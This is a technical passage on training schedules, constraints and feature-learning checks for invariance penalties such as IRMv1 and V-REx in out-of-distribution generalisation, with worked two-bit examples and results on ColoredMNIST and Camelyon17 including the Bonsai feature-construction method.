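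They therefore propose raising λ when the model starts to overfit the training environments. To test this, they raised λ at different epochs and compared the final test accuracy for each choice with the curve of the generalisation gap, the difference between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new data from the same distribution. They measured the gap using a validation set in which colour matched the label 85% of the time, the same as the training average. Test accuracy was highest when λ rose at about the time the gap began to widen.

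Within a few epochs, training accuracy reached 85% and test accuracy 15%, which is what a network that follows colour would score. Accuracy on images without colour kept improving after that, so the network was still learning shape. A plateau in training accuracy would therefore have been the wrong signal for raising the penalty weight.

The proposal has the advantage of needing no data from the test environment, but the evidence for it is thin. Krueger and colleagues formed the hypothesis from ColoredMNIST runs and then illustrated it on the same dataset. They describe the evidence as observational and say it needs testing on another task. They also lowered the learning rate in proportion as they raised λ, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the two changes. The rule also doesn't specify how wide the gap must be, which matters when the validation set is small and the gap fluctuates.

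Even so, the gap is a better clock than the number of steps. Ahuja and colleagues trained on between 1,000 and 60,000 images with the same 190-step wait and batches of 512. In 190 steps such a run goes through 60,000 images only a few times, but through 1,000 images about a hundred times or more. On the standard ColoredMNIST task the test accuracies were:

| Training images | ERM (%) | IRMv1 (%) |
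|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| 5,000 | 24.8 | 25.1 |
| 10,000 | 25.3 | 39.6 |
| 30,000 | 30.1 | 50.4 |
| 60,000 | 28.0 | 67.2 |

With 5,000 images or fewer, the penalty had almost no effect. It may have been switched on too late, because a network that has seen each image a hundred times may already have memorised it. But a small sample also makes the penalty unreliable, and the experiment varied only the amount of data, so it does not show how much switching the penalty on earlier would have helped.

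Ahuja and colleagues chose the penalty weight λ using held-out data from the training environments. Colour is as useful for prediction in this data as it is in training, so selecting on it would normally favour a weak penalty. However, the smallest λ they tried was 10,000, which ruled out a weak penalty from the start.

### The pretraining-epochs experiment

Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest test of timing. They trained a network with two hidden layers on ColoredMNIST with ERM for 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250 epochs, then switched to one of nine OOD methods: IRMv1, V-REx, Fish, IGA, Fishr, SD, CLOvE, RSC (which masks the features with the largest gradients) or LfF (which gives more weight to examples that a biased model gets wrong). Most methods used the full dataset at each step, so one epoch was one step.

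For each length of pretraining, they followed the same protocol as in the runs from random weights. They chose among five penalty weights, of 1,000 or more for most methods, and usually 25 stopping epochs, spaced 20 apart, both by test accuracy.

Pretraining helped most of the nine methods, all of which had failed without it, but the best length was hard to predict, and too much pretraining could cost more than 20 points. For six of the methods, Zhang and colleagues also give the score at the best length:

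| Method | Test accuracy after the best ERM pretraining (%) | Change from a random start (points) |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 69.3 ± 0.7 | +16.2 |
| Fishr | 69.2 ± 0.9 | +15.3 |
| IRMv1 | 68.9 ± 1.1 | +14.9 |
| SD | 65.5 ± 1.1 | +15.7 |
| CLOvE | 63.7 ± 2.5 | +19.8 |
| IGA | 50.7 ± 4.2 | −1.1 |

All six scored below the 72.1% that the network reached when trained without colour, and pretraining did not improve IGA at any of the five lengths.

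Choosing on the test set strengthens the evidence that the methods fail with zero epochs of pretraining, because they failed even with that advantage. This finding covers only strong penalties, since weights below 1,000 remain untested for most methods. The drop from too much pretraining is also solid, since it remained after Zhang and colleagues picked the best weight and stopping point again for each pretraining length. A user who kept λ fixed could see a larger drop.

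The scores in the table are less trustworthy as forecasts. Each is the best of up to 625 combinations of pretraining length, weight and stopping point, chosen using test data that a real user would not have. The random starts had only 125 combinations because their pretraining length was fixed at zero. As Zhang and colleagues note, this kind of tuning favours ERM pretraining, since test accuracy depends strongly on its length. It also selects the best stopping point, which helps because some of these methods drift back towards using colour if they train for long enough.

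Zhang and colleagues attribute the erratic effect of pretraining to the ravines and uphill stretches of the loss surface between the ERM solution and the invariant one, where small differences in the starting point can change where training ends. This is a problem for the overfitting rule because the ERM phase is the same for every method. The rule would give the same epoch for all of them, and that epoch may not suit penalties with different loss surfaces.

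### Replacing the weight with a constraint

An alternative is to fix how much violation of invariance is acceptable and let training find the weight. Ahuja and colleagues write the problem in this form:

$$\min_{\theta} R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\theta) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $R$ for the average risk, $P$ for the average IRMv1 penalty and $\varepsilon$ for the tolerance.

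Ahuja and colleagues proved that, for linear models with squared loss and sufficiently varied environments, a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ keeps the learned weights within $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the ideal ones. The amount of data needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the distance requires a quarter of the tolerance and sixteen times the data. The proof assumes that the weights cannot be close to zero, which excludes the constant zero predictor. Ahuja and colleagues used the step schedule in their experiments, so the results do not show how well constrained training works in practice.

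The standard way to solve such a problem introduces a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and the Lagrangian

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda) = R(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(P(\theta) - \varepsilon\big)$$

For a fixed model, consider the largest value that $\mathcal{L}$ can take over all λ ≥ 0. If the model meets the constraint, the second term is at most zero, so the largest value is $R(\theta)$. If it violates the constraint, $\mathcal{L}$ grows without limit as λ rises. Minimising this largest value over $\theta$ is thus the same as solving the constrained problem. The derivative of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to λ is $P(\theta) - \varepsilon$, so a gradient step upwards in λ, with step size η, is

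$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(P(\theta) - \varepsilon)\big)$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises while the penalty $P$ exceeds the tolerance and falls while $P$ is below it. Training alternates this update with ordinary gradient steps on $R + \lambda P$. Methods that update both the model and its multipliers (here, $\lambda$) in this way are called primal-dual.

The two-bit problem again makes a small example, this time with the V-REx penalty. Fix the digit logit at its best value, ln 3, and train only a colour logit $t$. Near $t = 0$ the mean risk and the variance of the risks are approximately

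$$R(t) \approx 0.562 - 0.2625\,t + 0.09375\,t^2, \qquad P(t) \approx (0.0375\,t)^2$$

Suppose the risks of the two environments may differ by at most 0.0075. Their standard deviation may then be at most 0.00375, which makes $\varepsilon$ about 0.000014 and limits the colour logit to 0.1. For any fixed λ, the loss is lowest at $t = 0.2625/(0.1875 + 0.0028125\lambda)$. Start with λ = 0, let η be 100,000, and train $t$ to its optimum between updates:

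1. At λ = 0, the colour logit is 1.40 and the penalty is 0.00276. The excess over $\varepsilon$ is 0.00274, so λ rises to 274.
2. At λ = 274, the colour logit drops to 0.27 and the penalty to 0.00011. The excess is now only 0.00009, so λ rises by 9, to 283.
3. At λ = 283, the colour logit is still 0.27, and λ rises by about another 9.

λ ends at 867, but the colour logit takes about 400 updates to fall to 0.11. The penalty is a square, so the excess becomes tiny long before the constraint holds. Multiplying η by ten does not help, because the first update then overshoots to λ = 2,742 and later updates lower λ by only about 13 each.

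Constraining the standard deviation instead of the variance removes most of this delay. The limit is the same, 0.00375, but the excess now shrinks in proportion to $t$ rather than to $t^2$. With η = 100, the two versions compare as follows:

| Updates | λ, variance | Colour logit | λ, standard deviation | Colour logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.40 | 0 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 274 | 0.27 | 4.88 | 0.43 |
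| 2 | 283 | 0.27 | 6.09 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 292 | 0.26 | 6.40 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 300 | 0.25 | 6.47 | 0.11 |
| Limit | 867 | 0.10 | 6.50 | 0.10 |

A fixed λ of 867 would have given the same solution as the variance constraint, so the constraint does not produce a better model in a problem this simple. The constraint is easier to set, because a user can state the tolerance in units of risk before training, while nothing in the task indicates that λ should be 867.

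### What the user still has to choose

The tolerance cannot be arbitrarily small, because a finite batch makes the penalty positive even for a perfectly invariant model. For the digit predictor in the two-bit problem, the loss on a single example has a variance of about 0.23. With $n$ examples from each of two environments, the V-REx penalty averages $0.23/(2n)$ by chance alone. For batches of 512, this is about 0.00022, sixteen times the tolerance in the example, so the update would raise λ forever even for a model that ignored colour. With all 25,000 images per environment, the average is about 0.0000045, well below the tolerance. A user can estimate this noise from the spread of the losses and should either set $\varepsilon$ above it or average the risks over many batches before computing the penalty.

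The step size η also replaces the switching time. A new network has outputs near zero and so incurs almost no penalty. λ therefore stays at zero, and training is the same as ERM until the network learns to use colour. The multiplier rule thus produces a pretraining phase automatically, but η determines how long it lasts. If the penalty then stays near 0.005, λ reaches 10,000 after about 190 updates when η is 10,500, and after only 19 when η is ten times larger. With the larger η, the penalty could become strong while the network is still learning shape.

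Memorisation causes the opposite error. When a network has fitted its training examples almost perfectly, the penalty on those examples falls below $\varepsilon$, so the rule starts to lower λ. The λ update uses only the penalty's value, not its gradient, so a user can compute the penalty on held-out examples from the training environments instead.

Updating λ after every gradient step, rather than after the model has converged, can make the two oscillate. The model is still reducing its use of colour when λ has already risen too far, and it returns to colour when λ has fallen too low. Control engineers meet the same problem in thermostats and motors and often solve it with a proportional-integral (PI) controller. The multiplier rule is the integral part, because λ is η times the accumulated excess. A PI controller adds a term for the current excess:

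$$\lambda_k = \max\Big(0,\; k_p\,(P_k - \varepsilon) + \eta \sum_{j \le k} (P_j - \varepsilon)\Big)$$

Here $k$ counts the updates and $k_p$ is a constant. The extra term responds immediately when the violation grows and eases off as soon as it shrinks, which damps the oscillation. In the standard-deviation version of the example, with η = 100 and one gradient step on $t$ (learning rate 0.1) between updates, the oscillation near the solution takes about 295 steps to halve under the integral rule alone. Adding the extra term with $k_p = 400$ reduces this to about 22 steps.

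*M-HOF-Opt* (2024), a method for training with several objectives at once, adapts its multipliers with a PI-like rule of this kind. With such a controller, the user chooses $\varepsilon$, η and $k_p$ instead of λ and the switching time. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ has a meaning the user can reason about, but η and $k_p$ still depend on the scale of the penalty, so the user has to search for them again whenever the loss or the dataset changes.

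## Checking which features the network learned before the penalty

An invariance penalty cannot favour the digit over the colour if the network has learned nothing about the digit. The features the network has learned by the time λ rises therefore matter as much as the schedule. ERM tends to learn simple, highly predictive features first, which can leave the invariant feature weak or missing.

### How one feature starves another

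The gradient of the logistic loss shows why order matters. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, let the logit be a weighted sum of features $x_k$ with weights $w_k$, and let $z$ be $y$ times the logit. This $z$ is the margin, which is positive when the prediction is correct. The loss on one example is $\ln(1+e^{-z})$, and a gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta$ changes each weight by

$$\Delta w_k = \eta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\, y\, x_k\, \sigma(-z) \,\right]$$

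The factor $\sigma(-z)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. It is 0.5 when training starts and 0.018 at a margin of 4. If colour predicted every label and had already produced a margin of 4 on every example, each example would push the digit weight 28 times less than at the start, even though the digit would be as informative as before.

This effect is called gradient starvation. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where it describes frequent features slowing the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, demonstrated the effect by training a network with 500 hidden units to classify points in a plane. The network used both coordinates when no straight line could separate the two classes, but only the horizontal one when the points were shifted slightly so that a line could. In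 the separable case, longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and a change of optimiser did not make the network use the vertical coordinate.

Label noise makes gradient starvation milder on ColoredMNIST. In the two-bit version, a model that uses colour alone at its best logit of 1.73 still gets 15% of the training examples wrong. Those examples keep the average of $\sigma(-z)$ at 0.255, so the gradient towards using the digit is 0.1275, about half its initial value of 0.25. A large network can remove this remaining gradient by memorising the misclassified examples, which may be one reason a long ERM phase can hurt.

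Simplicity bias is a related but separate tendency to learn simple functions of the input before complicated ones, even when both predict the label equally well. On ColoredMNIST, it leads the network to learn colour before shape, and gradient starvation can make the network's reliance on colour persist.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025) point out in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* that it is harder to say what counts as simple in natural data. They also proved, for regression, a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and test loss on data from the training distribution. Using the spurious feature can therefore improve performance on such data, so a good validation score does not show that the network has learned the invariant feature.

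### A theory of what ERM and IRMv1 learn

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed this stage of training in a small convolutional network. Each input has two patches, one with the features and one with random noise. The feature patch is

$$x_1 = y\,(a\,v_1 + b\,v_2)$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are fixed perpendicular directions of length 1. The sign $a$ is −1 with probability $\alpha$, the same in every environment, so $v_1$ is the invariant feature. The sign $b$ is −1 with probability $\beta_e$, which changes with the environment, so $v_2$ is the spurious one. Setting $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta_e = 0.1$ and $0.2$ reproduces the digit and colour of ColoredMNIST.

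The network applies a set of filters to both patches and adds up the results with fixed weights, so training changes only the filters. Chen and colleagues measure how far the filters have grown along $v_1$ and $v_2$.

Their first theorem, on ERM, assumes a linear activation, gradient descent with a suitable constant step size, many examples, and small initial weights and noise. It also assumes that both features predict the label correctly more than half the time, and that the spurious one does so more often on average. With high probability, the network learns both features, but the spurious one grows more at every step.

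This follows from the gradient. An example on which digit and colour agree pushes both weights equally, so the difference between the weights comes from examples on which the two features disagree. Colour is right and the digit wrong on 21.25% of the training data, while the opposite is true on only 11.25%.

With a linear activation and little noise, this network is essentially logistic regression on two bits. It converges to a digit logit of 1.10 and a colour logit of 1.73, the same as the ERM predictor in the earlier calculation. The digit logit is therefore as large as in the best digit-only predictor, and the model fails on reversed colours only because the colour logit is larger.

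That result is encouraging, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. Both features are single directions of equal length, so neither is harder to extract, and simplicity bias plays no part. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only the strength of the correlations, not how difficult a feature is to learn or how many features a network can hold. They extend the ERM result to non-linear activations only for early training, with an argument that uses squared loss.

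The second theorem covers IRMv1 from a random start. It allows smooth non-linear activations but requires a wide network, small initial weights, very little noise and a large λ (100 million in the accompanying simulation). By the time the penalty has fallen to a chosen small value, the filters have hardly grown along either direction. This agrees with the barrier in the two-bit calculation.

If ERM has converged, a single step of IRMv1 with a linear activation and the ColoredMNIST probabilities strengthens the digit feature and weakens the colour feature. The two-bit problem confirms this. At the ERM solution, the risk has zero slope, and the mean penalty has a slope of about −0.0026 along the digit logit and +0.0049 along the colour logit. The step therefore raises the digit logit and lowers the colour logit at any positive λ.

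If ERM has learned the colour but almost nothing about the digit, Chen and colleagues conclude that the IRMv1 step weakens the digit further. This is the basis for their claim that OOD penalties need well-learned features to start from. Their proof gives no value for the colour weight, however, and the direction of the step depends on it:

| Colour logit, with the digit logit at zero | Effect of the IRMv1 penalty on the digit |
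|---|---|
| 1.00 | weakens it; outweighs the risk term when λ exceeds about 8 |
| 1.56 | almost none |
| 1.73 (best colour-only predictor) | strengthens it |

The result therefore holds when ERM has only partly learned colour, but it reverses once ERM has fully learned it. Even then, the penalty may not keep helping, because the same step lowers the colour logit, and once that logit falls below 1.56 the penalty works against a digit logit that is still near zero. Neither one-step result shows where a full training run would end.

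### Starting from the right answer

The drift that Zhang and colleagues observed in 2022 had the opposite starting point, a network trained on images without colour. They tested six methods (IRMv1, V-REx, SD, IGA, Fishr and CLOvE), searching penalty weights up to 1,000 for SD and 100,000 for the others. Test accuracy fell, but it would have stayed close to 72% if the penalties had worked as intended. They left out three other methods because Fish did not learn the task and accuracy fell too quickly with RSC and LfF.

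They offer two explanations. The penalty may have spurious solutions, meaning predictors that use colour and still have a penalty of zero. Or it may be too weak, so that minimising the total loss leaves some violation in return for a lower risk. A larger λ would help only in the second case. The experiment does not distinguish between them, but the two-bit problem shows how large each effect could be.

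A weak penalty explains why the drift begins, since relying slightly on colour lowers the total loss at any finite λ, but it does not explain a large drift at λ = 100,000. Moving from the digit predictor to the ERM predictor lowers the mean risk by 0.208, which at this λ offsets a penalty of at most 0.0000021. The ERM predictor's IRMv1 penalty is 0.0033, about 1,600 times that limit. With V-REx at this λ, the best colour logit is about 0.001, too small to change any prediction.

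Exact spurious solutions do not explain it either, at least for IRMv1 and V-REx. Among predictors that reverse their output when both bits reverse, only the constant zero predictor and the digit predictor have zero IRMv1 penalty, and only predictors that ignore colour have zero V-REx penalty.

These calculations use exact risks, whereas the real network trained on 25,000 images per environment and could adjust its output on individual images. It may have learned to use colour while keeping the penalty on those images near zero. The penalty measured on the training sample would then have a spurious solution, even though the exact penalty has none. This seems the likelier explanation for IRMv1 and V-REx, but the published curves show only test accuracy.

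Someone repeating the experiment can tell the cases apart by logging risk and penalty separately. If test accuracy falls while the training penalty stays near zero, the network has found a spurious solution. If the penalty rises and risk falls by more than λ times that rise, the penalty is too weak. If the total loss rises, the problem is in the optimisation, for example because the step size is too large for such a steep penalty.

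SD needs a different explanation because it does not compare environments. Zhang and colleagues note that it pushes the network away from the digit solution by shrinking the outputs.

The drift also limits the claim by Chen and colleagues that networks rarely learn new features from OOD objectives. These networks had learned nothing about colour before the penalty was applied, but they came to use it while the penalty was on. Evidently, a network can still learn an easy feature at this stage if that feature lowers the risk.

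### Do ERM features suffice?

If ERM usually learns the invariant feature, a user could leave the featurizer alone and correct only the last layer. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) argued in *Domain-Adjusted Regression* that ERM often does learn it. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 image network with ERM on the training environments of several DomainBed datasets and froze its features. They then fitted a new linear classifier on labelled data from all the environments, including the test environment, but held out the examples used for scoring.

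This deliberate cheating improved accuracy by roughly 10 to 15 points over the best existing methods. Accuracy was usually close to that of a whole network trained with the same test-environment data, although it was about 5 points lower on a few environments. A linear classifier on the original pretrained features, without fine-tuning, did not reliably do well, so ERM on the training environments must have added something useful beyond the very large number of features.

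*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko et al., 2022) turned the idea into a practical method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). DFR trains a network with ERM on all the data, then refits only the last layer on a smaller set in which every group is equally common. In ColoredMNIST, the groups would be the four combinations of label and colour. Colour does not predict the label in this balanced set, so refitting does not reward the last layer for using it.

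Zhang and colleagues used Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task, to dispute the broader claim. They froze ERM features and trained the last layer on the three training hospitals with IRMv1, V-REx or CLOvE. With settings chosen on held-out images from those hospitals, all three methods reached 69.6% on the test hospital, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points over five seeds, compared with 66.6 ± 9.8% for ordinary ERM. They concluded that the ERM features were not rich enough.

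The experiment by Chen and colleagues complicates that conclusion. They also froze ERM features on Camelyon17, but fitted the last layer on a random split of the training and test data, and accuracy rose to 95.1%. A random split puts images from the same hospitals in both the fitting and the scoring data, so the 95.1% measures accuracy without a shift between hospitals. Still, the result shows that the features contain enough information to detect tumours when the classifier has seen labelled examples from every hospital.

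The two sides therefore tested different claims. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that a good linear classifier exists on ERM features, while Zhang and colleagues showed that training on data from the training hospitals did not reliably find it. Someone with no labels from the new hospital needs to find that classifier from the training hospitals alone. The features still matter for this. Zhang and colleagues built a representation to contain more features, froze it, and reached about 78% by training the last layer on the same three hospitals. Refitting the last layer with test data can miss this advantage. When Chen and colleagues did so, such richer representations scored 95.2% and 95.3%, almost the same as ERM features.

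The other WILDS datasets in the same comparison give mixed results. For these, Chen and colleagues refitted the last layer on a separate OOD validation set:

| Dataset | Measure | ERM (%) | ERM features, last layer refitted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | accuracy in the worst group | 55.5 | 77.3 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | accuracy in the worst region | 33.6 | 42.0 |
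| Amazon (product reviews) | accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 51.1 | 48.0 |
| iWildCam (animal photographs) | macro F1, averaged over species | 28.2 | 23.2 |

Refitting helped most on CivilComments, where the groups are known, and it lowered the score on two datasets. On iWildCam, the validation set has about 15,000 images for 186 species, so the new last layer may have been trained on too few images of the rare ones. A low score after refitting can therefore result from missing features or too little data.

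On ColoredMNIST, frozen ERM features were good but not sufficient. Using them, Chen and colleagues obtained 59.8% for IRMv1, 66.0% for V-REx and 67.7% for Fishr, compared with 72.0% for a network trained without colour. When they kept training the featurizer, the same methods reached 67.3%, 68.6% and 69.4%. Part of this difference may come from tuning, because they tried several lengths of ERM pretraining for the unfrozen runs but only one for the frozen runs.

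Later work has mostly narrowed the claim. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that networks sometimes discard important attributes towards the last layer. Retraining a classifier on selected features from all the layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. According to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), last-layer retraining works only if a network trained with ERM has learned both the core and the spurious features and its last layer relies too heavily on the spurious ones. The user has to measure whether a given network meets this condition.

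### Two checks before raising the penalty

The first check is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's frozen features to predict one property. On ColoredMNIST, the probe predicts whether the digit is below 5, using labels without added noise. On a real dataset, someone has to annotate the invariant feature on a few hundred examples, for instance by marking the animal's species in photographs with varied backgrounds.

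The probe's data should be balanced so that the spurious feature doesn't predict the class. In the pooled ColoredMNIST training data, colour agrees with the true digit class 67.5% of the time, so a probe can reach 67.5% accuracy on a network that encodes only colour. If each digit class were half red and half green, a probe on that network would score 50%. Training the same probe on an untrained network gives a second baseline, because random layers can preserve enough of the image for a probe to predict the digit class.

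A probe can reach high accuracy on a weak feature by giving it a large weight, whereas the penalised training starts from the feature at its actual size. Weight decay in the probe makes weak features look worse. Whitening, which rescales the features to equal variance and removes the correlations between them, removes that disadvantage. Rosenfeld and colleagues whiten the features of each environment separately before fitting their classifier, and *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) argues for whitening in probes. Running the probe with and without whitening shows whether a feature is absent or just small.

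The second check is to refit the last layer on balanced data and predict the actual label:

1. Set aside examples that the featurizer has not trained on, since a network that has memorised its training examples produces misleading features for them.
2. Sort them by label and spurious feature, and keep the same number from each group. The smallest group limits the total. In ColoredMNIST, colour contradicts the label in only 15% of training images, so a balanced set can include at most 30% of the images set aside.
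3. Freeze the featurizer, fit a logistic regression on part of the balanced set and score it on the rest.

Features that carry only colour give 50% accuracy here, and features that carry the digit perfectly give 75%. With 400 test images the standard error is about 2 points, which is small enough to tell these cases apart. The variation between training runs can be much larger. On Camelyon17 the standard deviation between seeds is 10 points, and with that much variation even an average over five runs has a standard error of 4.5 points.

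Often nobody knows what the spurious feature is. A user with data from three training hospitals can train the featurizer on two of them, then refit the last layer twice, once on the same two hospitals and once with part of the third hospital's data added. Scoring both versions on the rest of the third hospital's data repeats the comparison by Rosenfeld and colleagues without using the real test data. A probe that predicts the environment is a weaker substitute. On ColoredMNIST, it would not reveal that the network had learned colour, the spurious feature, because half the images in each environment are red.

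Both checks take little enough compute to run on several checkpoints from the ERM phase, which helps because features can get worse with more training. Chen and colleagues stopped ERM at 150 epochs on ColoredMNIST after finding that longer training severely reduced performance.

If the balanced set is large enough and the refit on it still scores near chance, the featurizer needs more or different pretraining before any penalty can help. If the refit scores well, the next step is to keep the featurizer frozen and train the last layer with the penalty on the training environments alone. A low OOD score then means the training environments are not enough to identify the right features, as seems to have happened on Camelyon17. If the frozen version works but accuracy falls when the whole network is trained, the featurizer is drifting and is better left frozen.

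## Pretraining for many features before applying the penalty

When a network lacks the invariant feature, one remedy is to pretrain it to learn many predictive features, including those that ERM neglects. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues proposed a method for this called Rich Feature Construction, or Bonsai.

### How Bonsai builds its features

Bonsai trains several models in turn, each on data that emphasises the mistakes of the earlier ones, and then merges them into one network:

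1. Train a first model with ERM on the pooled training data, and stop when it starts to overfit, as measured on a validation set.
2. Split the training examples into those the model classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
3. Train a second model from new random weights. At each step, compute the average loss on each group and follow the gradient of the larger one only.
4. Split all the data again according to the second model's errors, add the two new groups to the list, and train the next model on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
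5. Train one new featurizer with a separate linear head for each model. Each head learns to reproduce its model's predictions on the training data.

The last step is a form of distillation, which means training one network to imitate others. The heads are linear so that the featurizer has to extract the features itself. If each head were a deep network, the featurizer could pass the raw image through unchanged and the heads could still imitate their models. The distillation loss is the average loss over the examples that every model got right plus the average loss over the examples that at least one model got wrong. The second group therefore counts as much as the first even when it is small.

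The user then puts a single classifier on the new featurizer and trains with the penalty. This classifier can start from the average of the heads or from random weights. Zhang and colleagues tried both on Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task, and found no significant difference.

### Why the worst group forces a new feature

Let $\Phi$ be the features found so far, $w$ a linear classifier on them, and $C_i(\Phi, w)$ the average loss on group $i$. Give the groups non-negative weights $q_i$ that add up to 1. The mixture of groups on which the existing features do worst has the loss

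$$R = \max_{q}\, \min_{w} \sum_i q_i\, C_i(\Phi, w)$$

For a convex loss such as cross-entropy, von Neumann's minimax theorem allows the maximum and the minimum to change places. For a fixed $w$, the worst mixture puts all its weight on the worst group, so

$$R = \min_{w}\, \max_i\, C_i(\Phi, w)$$

Now let training change the features as well, and let $R'$ be the lowest worst-group loss it can reach:

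$$R' = \min_{w,\, \Phi'}\, \max_i\, C_i(\Phi', w)$$

The loss on any mixture is at most the loss on its worst group. So if $R'$ is smaller than $R$, the new features have a loss below $R$ on the mixture that was hardest for the old features. No linear classifier on the old features could achieve that, so the new features must contain something useful that the old ones lacked. This also means the algorithm never has to find the hardest mixture or merge the features between rounds, which saves computation.

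The two-bit version of ColoredMNIST shows the effect. A first model that predicts from colour is right on 85% of the examples and wrong on 15%, which splits them into two groups. If the groups are weighted equally, colour agrees with the label half the time, so the best predictor based on colour has a loss of 0.693, the same as a constant predictor. The digit agrees with the label 75% of the time in both groups, so the best predictor based on the digit has a loss of 0.562 in each. The second model can therefore get its worst-group loss below 0.693 only by using the digit.

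By this argument, a lower loss requires new features, but gradient descent may not find them, and they may not hold in a new environment. A large network could also reduce the worst-group loss by memorising the misclassified examples, so each round stops when the validation data show overfitting. Bonsai also needs a first model that makes mistakes. If colour predicted every label in both training environments, the first model would leave no misclassified group, and Bonsai would stop without searching for features of the digit.

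### Results on ColoredMNIST

Zhang and colleagues ran two rounds on ColoredMNIST and then applied six penalties, either to the whole network or to the last layer alone with the featurizer frozen:

| Method | ERM pretraining (%) | Bonsai (%) | Frozen Bonsai (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 68.9 | 66.5 ± 1.5 | 69.9 ± 0.6 |
| V-REx | 69.3 | 70.3 ± 0.4 | 69.9 ± 0.4 |
| Fishr | 69.2 | 70.2 ± 0.4 | 69.4 ± 0.8 |
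| SD | 65.5 | 69.8 ± 0.6 | 70.4 ± 0.4 |
| CLOvE | 63.7 | 67.1 ± 3.8 | 68.4 ± 0.8 |
| IGA | 50.7 | 69.4 ± 0.7 | 70.0 ± 0.8 |
| No penalty | 27.3 | 43.4 ± 2.8 | 35.6 ± 1.2 |

For IRMv1, V-REx and Fishr, frozen Bonsai features are at most one point better than the best ERM pretraining, and unfrozen Bonsai features are worse for IRMv1. But finding the best ERM pretraining length required a search on the test set, whereas Zhang and colleagues set the lengths of the Bonsai rounds using validation data from the training environments. They chose λ and the stopping point on the test set for all the results. Bonsai helps most clearly with SD, CLOvE and IGA, which did poorly at every length of ERM pretraining.

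Freezing also prevents most of the drift towards colour that occurred when training started from a network that used only shape. With frozen Bonsai features, test accuracy held up during training for every method except SD, which shrinks the logits regardless of which features produce them. Freezing probably helps partly because the last layer has only 391 trainable weights, compared with about 306,000 in the whole network, so it has much less capacity to fit individual images.

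The scores for unfrozen Bonsai come from short runs. Zhang and colleagues searched for the stopping point within the first 24 or 48 epochs, whereas the frozen runs could continue for 480 epochs or more. The table therefore doesn't show whether an unfrozen network would keep its accuracy in a long run.

### When the digit is the stronger feature

On ColoredMNIST, the second feature a network finds happens to be the right one. Some methods rely on this order and look for the second-easiest feature. One of them, Predict then Interpolate (PI), reached 70.9% on the standard task, slightly more than any penalty reached on frozen Bonsai features.

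Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption with inverse ColoredMNIST, in which different noise levels make the digit more predictive than the colour. PI fell to 51.0 ± 4.7%. The six penalties on frozen Bonsai features scored between 71.9% and 84.0%:

| Method | Inverse ColoredMNIST (%) |
|---|---|
| V-REx | 84.0 ± 1.2 |
| Fishr | 82.6 ± 1.4 |
| SD | 81.9 ± 1.3 |
| IRMv1 | 80.3 ± 2.2 |
| IGA | 78.5 ± 3.6 |
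| CLOvE | 71.9 ± 0.7 |
| No penalty | 71.7 ± 0.7 |
| PI | 51.0 ± 4.7 |

Bonsai's advantage here is that it keeps the features from every round, so the penalty can determine which ones are used. CLOvE did not improve this selection, since training with it scored the same as training without a penalty.

Chen and colleagues built a similar dataset in which the digit matches the label 90% of the time and colour matches it 80% or 75% of the time. A network trained with ERM scored 73.1%, while one trained without colour scored 86.6%. This gap is surprising because, if the digit and colour were two clean bits, ERM would give the digit a logit of 2.20 and colour a logit of 1.24, so the digit would decide every prediction and reversing the colours would not lower accuracy. A plausible reason for the gap is that some handwritten digits are ambiguous, so the evidence from their shape is weak and colour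 decides the prediction.

### Results on Camelyon17

Camelyon17 is a harder test because nobody has listed its spurious features. In the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues chose settings using held-out images from the three training hospitals and averaged over five random seeds:

| Starting features | ERM (%) | IRMv1 (%) | V-REx (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6 ± 9.8 | 68.6 ± 6.8 | 69.1 ± 8.1 |
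| Bonsai, two rounds | 72.8 ± 3.2 | 71.6 ± 4.2 | 73.4 ± 3.3 |
| Bonsai, two rounds, frozen | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 78.0 ± 2.1 | 77.9 ± 2.7 |
| Bonsai, three rounds, frozen | 72.9 ± 5.3 | 72.7 ± 5.5 | 72.7 ± 5.4 |

Two frozen rounds raised accuracy by almost 12 points over ERM and cut the spread between seeds to about a quarter. Freezing accounts for roughly five of those points, and the penalties contributed nothing measurable. When Zhang and colleagues instead chose settings using the separate validation hospital, ERM scored 78.6%, IRMv1 79.1% and V-REx 79.5%, differences that are also within the noise.

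The improvement comes from combining features across rounds, not from one good round. The separate models from the first three rounds scored 66.6%, 73.2% and 61.8% on the test hospital, all below the 78.2% reached by combining features from two rounds. Freezing the features also made tuning easier, because accuracy changed smoothly with λ instead of erratically.

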